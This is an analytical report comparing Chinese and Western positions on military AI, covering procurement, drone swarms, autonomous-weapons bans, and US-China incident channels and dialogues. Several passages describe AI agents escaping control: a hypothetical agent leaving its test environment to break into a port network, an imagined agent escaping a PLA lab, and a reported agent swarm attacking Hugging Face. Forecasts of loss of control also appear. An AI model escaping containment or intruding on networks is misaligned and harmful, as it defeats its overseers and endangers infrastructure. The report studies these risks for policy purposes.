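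Companies have good reason to bid even for small public contracts because, according to McFaul and colleagues, these can lead to secret or invitation-only work, often at higher margins than civilian sales. The government also offers subsidies and tax incentives to firms that adapt their products to military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

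Like the PLA's published requests, these notices leave out classified purchases. More than a quarter of them give no value, and notices from the first four months of 2023 are missing. The disclosed contracts came to $535.5 million, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. McFaul and colleagues cannot tell whether military-civil fusion or the general growth of China's technology industry caused the newcomers' success. AI+ cannot have caused it, because that programme began eight months after the data end.

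### A bearing in three minutes

AI can also help engineers design weapons and help factories produce them. Researchers at Chongqing University built ChatBearing, a system that designs rolling bearings, the rings of balls or rollers that let a shaft turn with little friction. They described it in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese defence engineering journal. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI is massively increasing China’s new weapon development speed* summarizes a May 2026 *South China Morning Post* report on the work.

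A language model analyses the requirements and plans the task. It uses engineering software to calculate loads and predict how long a bearing will last, searches a database of thousands of bearing records, and corrects its own errors. The system reportedly cut design time from several hours to under three minutes and reduced the total weight of the bearings.

The researchers tested ChatBearing on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on drivetrains for electric vehicles. Civilian and military engineering overlap here, since the same tool can serve a power company and a helicopter maker. The tests do not show that China now develops weapons much faster. In a hypothetical case where a gearbox takes 200 working days to design, build and test, and an engineer spends half a day on its bearings, saving that half day would shorten the project by 0.25 percent. The gain would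 be larger if similar tools designed hundreds of parts, or if better first designs needed fewer tests.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Chinese weapons developers work on networks with no connection to the internet, so they cannot use most current language models with their data. Engineers can copy an open-weight model onto an isolated network, but they would still need their own chips and secure software there, which is why many of these experiments stay in less sensitive research.

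### How much of the data loop is proven?

Luong makes a larger claim for broad application in *Two Loops*, the paper for the American congressional commission. In one loop, developers improve each other's open models. In the other, which resembles Yu's argument about factories, companies install cheap open models, developers improve the models with data that isn't available on the internet, and companies find more uses for the better models. Luong thinks this advantage could grow without the most advanced chips, because many industrial tasks need only small models.

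The start of this process is well documented. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in late 2025 were Chinese. The most popular was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance had adapted from one of Alibaba's. Luong also cites a factory in Guangdong where cameras and AI improved quality inspection, reduced equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. This example shows that production-line data can be useful in the factory that collects them, but not that the data reached a model developer or helped a second factory.

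The later steps are conjecture. Luong writes that specialized data "may compound into advantages" that American companies cannot easily copy, but gives no measurements showing that a general model improves this way. The paper also contains evidence against a strong effect. Tang Jie of Z.AI wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". Microsoft estimated that 16.3 percent of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3 percent in the United States, though its coverage of China was weaker.

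Luong says little about weapons, so the claim that better factory models lead to a stronger army is a further inference. It is most plausible for robots. A robot that learns to balance on rough ground can use that skill on a building site or a battlefield, and the Chinese robotics companies AgiBot and Fourier have released training data that anyone can use. The inference is least plausible for target recognition. Pictures of cracked steel would not teach a model to find a camouflaged missile launcher, and the PLA still lacks much of the military data needed to train one that could.

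### A drone swarm, part by part

Mass production matters most for weapons that an army expects to lose. Chinese factories can make a million or more cheap, capable drones a year, while American factories make tens of thousands at several times the price, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Israeli newspaper Globes published in Hebrew. In 2024 Chinese state television showed Swarm 1, a truck that can launch up to 48 drones at once. Several trucks could reportedly launch a swarm of 200 that would split into groups to scout, strike and deceive the enemy.

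The parts of such a swarm depend on frontier AI to very different degrees:

| Part of the swarm | What it needs from frontier AI | What it needs from mass production |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes, motors and batteries | Almost nothing | Cheap parts of even quality, in very large numbers |
| Recognizing targets | Little; a small model trained on military images can run on the drone | Cheap cameras and processors |
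| Flying together | Little; mainly specialized algorithms for dividing tasks and avoiding collisions | Enough drones to test whole swarms and lose some |
| Coping with jamming | Some, if the enemy keeps changing its methods | Spare radios and several kinds of navigation sensor |
| Planning the attack | Possibly a lot, if software must turn a commander's general order into a plan and revise it | Little |
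| Replacing losses | Almost nothing | Factories, stocks and transport that keep working during a war |

A drone carries only a small battery and processor, so the model it runs has to be small whether or not its country leads in AI. For most of the parts in the table, being six months behind the frontier would make little difference. CSET suggested in 2021 that the PLA might put AI directly on its vehicles because its networks are vulnerable, which would make small models even more useful. The frontier gap matters more when a swarm has to interpret an unfamiliar situation by itself.

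Chinese research on swarms fits this division. Engineers at a university linked to the military trained defending drones to choose targets as hawks choose prey, and attacking drones to dodge as doves do. In a test of five against five, the defenders destroyed all the attackers within 5.3 seconds. That takes specialized training rather than the most advanced chatbot. But a human enemy would change tactics after the first defeat, and a contest between ten drones is weak evidence of how 200 would behave under jamming.

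### What factories cannot supply

Demonstrations of Chinese drones seldom show how autonomous the drones are. State broadcasters called the drones in a 2025 parade AI-enabled, but Bresnick asks in Desmarais' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* whether they choose targets or only navigate. He gives little weight to videos of robot dogs because someone off-screen may be steering them. Frank O'Donnell of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network points out in the same article that demonstrating a swarm looks impressive and carries little risk of failure. Both note that China has not tested its AI-assisted weapons in a real conflict.

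A factory that uses AI well can produce thousands of identical drones, but a fault in the software will be in all of them. The PLA would still have to secure the swarm's communication links, train officers to use it and find out how it fails against an enemy who fights back.

Some military work may also need a model at or very near the frontier. Hacking is the clearest case, because one newly discovered flaw can open a network that many weaker tools failed to enter. Zhou Hongyi, the head of the Chinese company 360 Security, said that such a powerful bug-finding tool "can't remain solely in American hands", according to *China develops extremely 'powerful weapon' that has flipped the AI race* (Lepore, 2026), a *Daily Mail* story based on the *Wall Street Journal*. Zhou, who was promoting his company's own tool, claimed that it was comparable to Anthropic's Mythos. He argued for building it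 because China could not do without this ability.

The fear that American AI could expose China's nuclear missiles is a harder case for broad application. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies found this fear among military researchers. Large numbers of cheap drones would do little to protect a launcher that the United States had already found. Specialized software and good satellites could do much of the searching, so the danger does not depend entirely on who has the best language model. But sorting so much satellite data takes a lot of computing power, and the United States has far more of it than China.

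### What follows for the trade-off

A state can give up the race for the best model and still compete militarily. It may fall behind in hacking and intelligence analysis while pulling ahead in cheap drones. Huang's goal of "not losing" is therefore less reassuring to American planners than it seems, whatever he intends by it. American controls on advanced chips also slow drone production less than they slow the training of frontier models.

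Applying AI across industry has military value, which makes it harder for China to decide who gets its scarce chips. Using them to train a frontier model could help China find flaws in foreign networks, while spreading them among factories and robotics firms could help it produce more weapons, and it might need to do both in a war over Taiwan.

An AI project in a Chinese factory has a specific military connection when the PLA signs a contract, supplies its own data or tests the product with its troops. Treating every factory AI project as military would be a mistake, because better steel and cheaper bearings have always helped armies too, and by that standard no industrial policy is purely civilian.

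Defenders of Chinese policy can reply that the United States also brings commercial AI into its armed forces, and the evidence supports them. McFaul and colleagues took the term "nontraditional vendor" from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body that published a report on scaling up these vendors' work for the American military. They also describe how officials under Hu studied American practice when looking for ways to combine China's civilian and military resources.

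This is a good answer to the claim that military-civil fusion is a uniquely Chinese threat. But it also gives each government reason to see the other's commercial AI as a military resource. An agreement that slowed only frontier models would not affect most of the technology in a drone swarm.

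## What limits on military AI do Chinese experts propose, and what has been agreed?

In 2021, the Chinese government published a *Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Qi Haotian's summary in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Beijing wants all countries, especially major powers, to develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly. In its November 2025 arms control white paper, the government added that all countries should help write the rules for AI, outer space and cyberspace.

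The defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, repeated the message in March 2026, when a reporter asked about claims that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He said that people must control all relevant weapon systems, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). None of these statements contains a rule that an inspector could apply to a particular weapon.

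The vagueness may be deliberate. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), a study of official, military and academic texts, concludes that Chinese actors use ambiguity to balance international cooperation against national security. It also finds that "human control" in these texts means control led by the Party. Party control is about who commands the armed forces, so a machine that reliably carried out the leadership's orders might satisfy it. An American reader is likely to take the phrase to mean that a human operator can refuse to fire.

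### A ban with five conditions

China is more specific about autonomous weapons. In its 2022 paper for the UN talks, the government rejects only the "unacceptable" ones, which are lethal, independent of people, unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to learn unpredictably. A weapon must presumably have all five features, since almost every weapon is lethal. A drone that obeys a recall order therefore escapes the ban, and so do other hypothetical systems:

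| Hypothetical system | Why it falls outside the "unacceptable" class |
|---|---|
| A gun turret that fires at anyone who crosses a line, with software that never changes | It does not learn |
| A swarm that attacks only ships whose radar signals match a stored list | It does not kill indiscriminately |
| A missile that chooses its target inside an area an officer has approved | A person takes part |
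| Software that recommends hundreds of targets a day to a commander | It gives advice and does not use force |

The first three are still autonomous weapons. The class China would ban contains only weapons that few commanders would want, because a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately endangers its own side. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, so much of what China would ban is already unlawful to use.

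The narrow definition makes a ban easier for military powers to accept, and China says the "acceptable" weapons must stay under human control. But outsiders would find it very hard to check which class a weapon belongs to, because engineers can switch off a drone's recall function or switch on learning with a software update that doesn't change how the drone looks.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed one, and about 100 states supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection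 can block a mandate.

The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

Khaama Press and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) does not name China as a supporter or an opponent of a treaty. Once others had blocked the treaty, Beijing had no need to take a side in public, but it may have to in the next two years. The conference's Swiss president expects the experts to work out which weapons to ban and which to permit under regulation. China's paper already divides weapons this way, so the argument will probably be over which weapons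 belong in each category.

### Neither would sign

China and the United States have also stopped endorsing the declarations from a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. According to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, China endorsed the declaration at The Hague in 2023 but abstained in Seoul a year later, when the United States and more than 60 other countries signed. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, but China and the United States did not.

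Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the Chinese readout of the summit. Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department said China would go ahead with military intelligentization without entering an arms race, and would keep its policy transparent. He did not say why China would not sign the declaration.

Jin Liang, a reporter for the official newspaper Beijing Daily, writes that China finds terms such as "responsible use" too vague and fears that rules would lock in the lead of the countries that started early. Jin adds that China is catching up quickly and needs room to develop and deploy military AI. According to Jin, the United States wants to protect its head start and keep its intentions unclear in areas such as autonomous weapons.

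These are one journalist's views, but they are franker than the official readout. Jin attributes almost the same motive to both governments, which is to avoid rules that would restrict what they expect to do. The complaint about vague wording is less persuasive, because Beijing's own principles are no more precise. Jin's best point is that each country worries the other would sign and then cheat, and military secrecy makes compliance hard to verify.

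### Five facts in the first hours

Qi's main proposal is a channel for AI incidents, which would need much less trust than a treaty. The two sides would use it only to establish whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", not to settle blame or resolve the crisis. They would quickly exchange a short list of facts so that uncertainty did not push either of them into retaliating.

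Suppose an AI agent belonging to a Chinese company breaks into the network of an American port, and the cranes stop. Using Qi's list, Beijing might send the following message, though each item would also tell Washington something Beijing may prefer to hide:

| Fact on Qi's list | What Beijing might send | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | The agent left its test environment between 02:00 and 02:40 | How quickly Chinese monitors notice an escape |
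| Affected sector | Port logistics only | What else Chinese investigators can see on American networks |
| Confidence in attribution | Fairly sure that the agent is the company's | The evidence and sources behind that judgement |
| Signs of spoofing | None; the company's login records match | How China recognizes a forged record |
| Containment | The company has cut the agent's access and is looking for copies | That copies may still be running |

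Washington could check the times against the port's logs, and continuing attacks would show that containment had failed. It could not check whether the escape was an accident, and a government that had ordered the attack would also call it one. The channel is therefore most useful when the incident is a real accident and both governments want to stop it. In a deliberate attack, it could give the attacker extra time.

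Dong Ting of CISS proposes adding an arrangement for handling fake videos and similar material to the existing crisis channels, so that the governments could consult each other before responding in public. She points to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders used it during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. She writes that it resolved none of their fundamental disputes but gave them a few more hours before making irreversible decisions.

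Dong also wants the two countries' labels for AI-generated images to be compatible, so that each could trace where the other's images came from. Compliance would be unusually easy to check without either government revealing secrets, because anyone can test whether a label survives when a file crosses the border. But a forger would choose a tool that adds no label, so the measure would mostly help in cases where nobody meant to deceive.

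Hotlines have a plainer weakness, familiar from Austin's unanswered calls in 2023: no template helps if nobody picks up.

### Red lines for each step

In 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle. Britain and France have already issued similar statements, according to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025), so only Russia's agreement would add much. Sun also wants to extend the principle to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect, which would be chosen through unofficial talks.

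His more original idea is to look for a red line at each step of a nuclear system. He names no such lines in the collection, but he says more in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, where he distinguishes three levels of human control. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, it acts while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it acts alone.

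Sun would require one of the first two for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. Some surveillance and logistics systems could gradually operate alone, as long as they were reliable and people could trace their actions afterwards.

This rule is usable for a supply depot, where people can correct an error the next day. It is harder to apply to a satellite that watches for missiles, because the satellite is part of both surveillance and nuclear command. If it counts as surveillance, software could screen its data unsupervised, and tracing an error after a launch would be too late. Sun's method most needs an explicit red line for early warning.

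Governments can promise human control over nuclear weapons much more easily than they can prove it. Sun writes that human control must be demonstrable because in many systems the person only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. A country could prove that its officers have real control by showing how long they have to decide, what they see on their screens and who can overrule them, but an enemy planning to paralyse its nuclear command would want that information.

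### Four phases of an AI crisis

Melanie Sisson, a Brookings scholar, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. In the initiation phase, an AI system fails or a government uses one provocatively. The other country sees an action, such as a drone crossing a border, which has effects, such as deaths or a damaged power station. In the response phase, the harmed country may retaliate with its own AI systems, which can also fail and restart the cycle.

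The phases suggest using better testing before initiation and a hotline between effect and response. But governments would have to decide which failures to deal with first, and Sisson finds no good way to rank them. Multiplying probability by seriousness fails because nobody can estimate the probability. Counting foreseeable scenarios leaves out the unforeseeable ones. Ranking by maturity, as CAICT did for civilian risks, requires constant updating. Sun prefers to start with systems close to deployment while watching for immature ones that might suddenly come into use.

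Colin Kahl of the American team explains why the limits themselves would be hard to check. AI software for hacking can sit in civilian as well as military networks, and a drone that contains AI looks the same as one that doesn't. An inspector would need such close access that the inspection could become a form of spying. Kahl nevertheless lists steps that both countries could take without regret:

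| Proposed limit | Could the other side check it? | What a government might fear to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of exercises with drone swarms and similar systems | Partly; satellites may see the drones but not how autonomous they are | Tactics and readiness |
| A person must authorize any weapon use in routine encounters at sea or in the air | Only after an incident, from records the owner controls | Its rules for opening fire |
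| No use of AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command | Only if the victim detects the intrusion and identifies the culprit | How well it monitors its nuclear networks |
| No AI-made imitations of official messages, with agreed ways to verify voice and text | Yes, for the verification; both sides can test it together | Very little |
| Exchange of testing principles and procedures, without code | The documents, yes; whether units follow them, no | Weaknesses that testing has found |

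Kahl's proposal to protect official messages looks like the best place to start, since a forged call from one side's defence minister to the other would hurt both governments. Sun's list overlaps with Kahl's but goes further. He wants the two governments to notify each other of new deployments as well as exercises, to report after operations, and to simulate crises together. A government would probably resist notifying its rival of deployments, because a new weapon's value often depends on surprise.

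Chinese participants use "red lines" in different senses. Sun means military uses of AI that nobody may adopt. Xiao Qian, in her reply to Sisson, means subjects on which national security rules out cooperation, and she wants each government to identify these and then stop adding to them. Negotiators who agree to "discuss red lines" could therefore come prepared to discuss different things. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, continues the discussion by pairing an American and a Chinese author on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

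### Slowing the machine down

CISS has held similar talks with Europeans. Its *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) covers four rounds in 2024 and 2025, organized with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group in Geneva. In one exercise, the experts considered a decision-support system that mistakes civilian vessels for military ones. They traced the danger to poor training data, automated decisions, and the lack of any standard way for agencies and countries to contact each other after such a mistake. A second exercise dealt with AI weapons in a land war and who would be responsible for unintended harm.

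Their most distinctive recommendation is to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to think, which directly addresses Qi's fear of compressed decision time. But the other side can't see a delay built into software, and an officer could remove it in minutes when a war began. Each army would also worry that it was the only one waiting. The measure makes more sense as a precaution a military takes for its own protection than as a treaty obligation.

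The participants asked for defence and foreign ministry officials to attend as observers, which suggests that their ideas were not reaching governments as well as they hoped. Chinese scholars disagree about how much unofficial talks achieve. Qi writes that they have had "tangible policy impact". Jiang (2026) is less impressed, noting that Chinese and American experts warned about cyberattacks on nuclear command but that the warning did not appear in what the two governments agreed.

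### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Official talks grew out of a meeting between Xi and Biden at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and the two sides describe that meeting differently. Sun calls it a cautious but meaningful step. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

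Xi and Biden nevertheless reached their agreement on AI and nuclear weapons when they met in Peru in November 2024. (Qi misdates this to December.) The agreement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons and includes no inspections. The Los Angeles Times overstates it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

Little followed for over a year. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI, according to Sun. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that China raised the subject, nobody discussed it in depth, and no further talks had taken place by early May 2026.

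Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had caused alarm in Washington and Beijing that spring and led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel. Later in May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI.

The U.S. and Chinese governments went further in Washington in late September, when they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Despite the American name, the talks are about AI in general, not only machines cleverer than people.

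Neither government defined an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. He added that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold. China's 2025 reporting rules already partly meet these requirements. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

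On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met the following week in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, the day before the summit opened, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

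The September channel resembles the one Qi proposed, which CISS had published three months earlier. He may not have influenced it, since American officials were already discussing a channel in May. His proposal also lists what to say in the first hours, and the governments had not announced such a list.

### Why begin elsewhere?

Sun advises the two governments not to rush into substantive military talks. He argues that nuclear weapons are too sensitive for either side to become more open about them soon, and that neither trusts the other enough to accept promises it cannot verify. He would have them reaffirm existing principles on military AI and put more effort into civilian subjects, including loss of control, terrorist misuse, deepfakes and unemployment. They can discuss why chatbots invent facts, for example, without helping each other militarily.

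The September agreement and Bessent's plan for exchanging test methods mostly follow this approach. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He said China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up.

Qi would go further and make military AI a core subject of security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons. The CNAS article likewise urged Trump to begin with nuclear operations and have experts work out the details. The argument for this approach is that a civilian dialogue could run smoothly for years without covering the most dangerous systems.

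The record only partly supports Sun. The Geneva talks, which covered AI risks broadly, stalled over export controls, while the one principle the two countries had agreed on by the end of 2024 concerned nuclear weapons. They could agree because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither had to open anything for inspection. The difficulty of a subject depends on how much each side must disclose, and military subjects usually require the most disclosure.

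An incident channel will eventually have to cover military incidents. If an agent escaped from a PLA laboratory and entered an American network, the two governments would badly need the channel, but Beijing would have strong reasons to conceal the agent's origin. Sisson told VOA that both leaders should be told quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command. The September announcements refer only to "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" and do not specify whether these include military ones.

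## How do these views compare with Western positions?

Western governments, companies and scholars disagree about AI at least as much as their Chinese counterparts do. Some American critics have more in common with Huang Ping or Cai Cuihong than with their own government.

### What would the winner of the race get?

The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the most in wealth and military power. The administration therefore wants lighter regulation, more data centres and electricity, and exports of complete American AI systems to allies. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) reports that the plan also called for evaluations of Chinese frontier models and stricter enforcement of chip controls, but that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three evaluations.

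President Trump's shorter version is "whoever wins AI, wins", quoted by Castillo and Chan (2026) in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. In practice he has balanced winning against other aims. He has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, and Washington has to worry that Beijing could restrict the rare earths used in missiles and drones.

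Some Americans go further and believe one side could win the race permanently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for a lead large enough to dominate the world. The argument is that AI capable of improving itself could turn a lead of months into one of years. The leader could then use its AI to build weapons or disable a rival's forces before the rival caught up, and then stop everyone else from building anything comparable.

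In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin draws on 35 years of helping American companies build technology businesses in China to question these steps. He notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and expects competitors to copy any AI breakthrough. Armies are also slow to use new models. The Pentagon can take more than 12 months to approve one for its most sensitive work, and American forces reportedly planned their operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. A lead of a few months might therefore disappear before any unit could use it, unless the government was willing to attack with an untested system.

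The delays are good evidence of how the Pentagon works now, but a government that believed it had a decisive lead could waive its procedures. Graylin also puts the frontier gap at two to three months, well below the six or seven that most tests suggest.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that nobody defines what a lead in AI means. A country might be ahead in mathematics and behind in drones, and being ahead on a test matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. He also fears that a large American lead would give Chinese leaders who expected to become helpless in two years a reason to move against Taiwan or sabotage American laboratories now.

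### Slower, but still ahead

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the frontier should advance more slowly and the United States should stay in front. He wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up AI research, and because the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could have caused a catastrophe if it had been more capable. He worries that such a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

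His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with almost as much access as employees. Anthropic has promised to admit them whatever its rivals do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments that both sides could verify.

Bauschard explains that, in Amodei's view, the democracies could slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. With a seven-month lead, American companies could spend up to seven extra months on safety before Chinese models caught up. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible" and asks Washington to withhold advanced chips, stop smuggling and prevent unauthorized distillation.

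Anthropic supported the chip controls long before it proposed a slowdown. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they were "even more existentially important" than before. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor Washington could control.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" also led to talk of a coordinated slowdown. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and one other company responded by supporting the idea, but neither formally paused. The Center warned that important groups might not engage with the idea of a slowdown until Washington or Beijing treated it as at least a possibility.

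Other people who fear AI think Amodei asks for too little. Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence to set an example of safety, and that this encourages its rivals to race too.

### A contest that lasts decades

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, thinks a lead of a few months matters much less than the White House or Anthropic believes. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, shift the balance of power as they spread slowly through an economy. The country that trains enough ordinary engineers to use them gains more than the one that makes the first breakthrough.

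In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding disputes Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military AI capability "in weeks, not years". He notes that electrification took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Even a three-person OpenAI team that let AI write all its code had to spend every Friday for a time cleaning up the results. He argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls bring smaller benefits and give China time to build its own chip industry.

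Ding and Huang agree that using AI widely matters more than leading at the frontier, but Huang thinks China is good at spreading the technology and Ding does not. Ding finds a Chinese "diffusion deficit". For example, Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. In a forthcoming paper, he concludes that China shares technology, facilities and staff between its military and civilian sectors much less efficiently than the United States does. Cloud use is a reasonable measure of adoption in offices but a poor one in steelworks, where Huang's case is stronger.

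The best objection to both Ding and Graylin is that AI might improve itself. Generators and atomic bombs never designed their successors, so the history of either technology may be a poor guide to AI. One of Ding's readers likewise complained that he hardly considers how fast AI might improve. Ding's example from OpenAI partly answers this, because it shows that people still had to reorganize their work around AI. But the example comes from one small team, and later models may need less supervision.

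Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers compete along lines of progress other than the frontier, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. That fits China's uneven record, most of which is hidden by asking who is ahead "in AI". China's best models trail at the frontier, but its open models are among the most downloaded in the world, and by Graylin's count it accounts for 54 percent of industrial robot installations.

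### Five questions, with disagreement on both sides

Humanitarian organizations and several European governments focus more on what machines should be allowed to do to people than on which country is ahead. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues, on legal and moral grounds, that killing requires a human judgement about a particular target in a particular place. Since 2021 it has called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are designed to target people or whose effects nobody can predict. The treaty would also limit where and for how long armies may use other autonomous weapons. Austria supports a binding treaty, while Britain has long argued that existing law is enough.

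| Question | Chinese positions | Western positions |
|---|---|---|
| What does winning mean? | Huang: not losing is enough. Cai: nobody wins for good. Di: Chinese open models spread across the world | White House: the largest ecosystem and control of standards. Bostrom: a lead that could be permanent. Ding: the widest use over decades |
| How much does a small lag matter? | Huang: little within one generation. Yao Shunyu: a great deal in programming | Amodei: a lead pays for caution. Graylin: little. CNAS: a model can be dangerous while it is behind |
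| What is the main danger of military AI? | Qi: leaders lose time to think. Many PLA writers: China falls behind, or its systems fail | Anthropic: China gets new abilities first. ICRC: machines kill without human judgement |
| How likely is loss of control? | CAICT: unlikely soon. TC260: already a "prominent" risk with agents. Zeng Yi's group: a threat to human survival | Amodei: serious within a year. Ding: doubts that very advanced AI will arrive so soon |
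| Which limits are acceptable? | Government: a ban on a narrow class of weapons. Sun: a red line at each nuclear step. Zhou Hui: a power to suspend development | US government: its own reviews and no weapons treaty. ICRC: binding rules. Amodei: an agreed pace, with chip controls |

Some Chinese and Western experts hold similar views. Cai would largely agree with Graylin that the contest has no finish line, and Zeng's group is closer to Amodei's position than CAICT is. PLA planners who want to deploy AI before the enemy does have much the same reasons as American planners who want to do so.

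CNAS argues, as few others do, that Chinese models should be judged by what they can do rather than by how far they lag behind the best American ones. If, to use invented numbers, a model needs a score of 100 to run a cyberattack on a power grid by itself, a Chinese model that scores 105 can do so whether the best American model scores 110 or 200. A better American model might help the defenders, but a wider lead would not make the Chinese model safe. Huang also bases his case for application on what a model can do, but he sees that capability as an economic opportunity, while CNAS sees it as a threat.

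Some of the disagreement about loss of control comes from when each party wrote. CAICT made its low estimate before the attack on Hugging Face, while Amodei and TC260 wrote after it. But neither CAICT nor TC260 has endorsed Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months.

### Who checks the weapons?

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. In 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. The declaration is separate from the summit documents that China and the United States recently declined to sign.

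| | What it requires | Who reviews the weapon | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023 | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force; realistic testing | Senior Pentagon officials, before development and again before fielding | The Pentagon, which can also rewrite it |
| Political Declaration | Legal reviews, trained users, testing, and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves | Each government reviews its own systems | Nobody; it is not legally binding |
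| Chinese papers of 2021 and 2022 | Prudent use, human control, and a ban on weapons with all five "unacceptable" features | No public reviewer | Nobody outside China; the Party commands the PLA |

The directive bans no category of weapon, and "appropriate" does not mean a person must approve each shot. Some defensive systems need no senior review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Still, the directive names officials who must approve a weapon and can answer for it afterwards, and Qi cites no Chinese equivalent.

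China goes further than the United States in one respect, because it supports an international ban on some autonomous weapons, though a narrow one. The ICRC's proposed ban is much broader. It would cover a gun turret that fires at anyone who crosses a line, because the turret targets people. China's ban would not cover the turret unless it could learn, and the US directive would allow it if senior officials approved.

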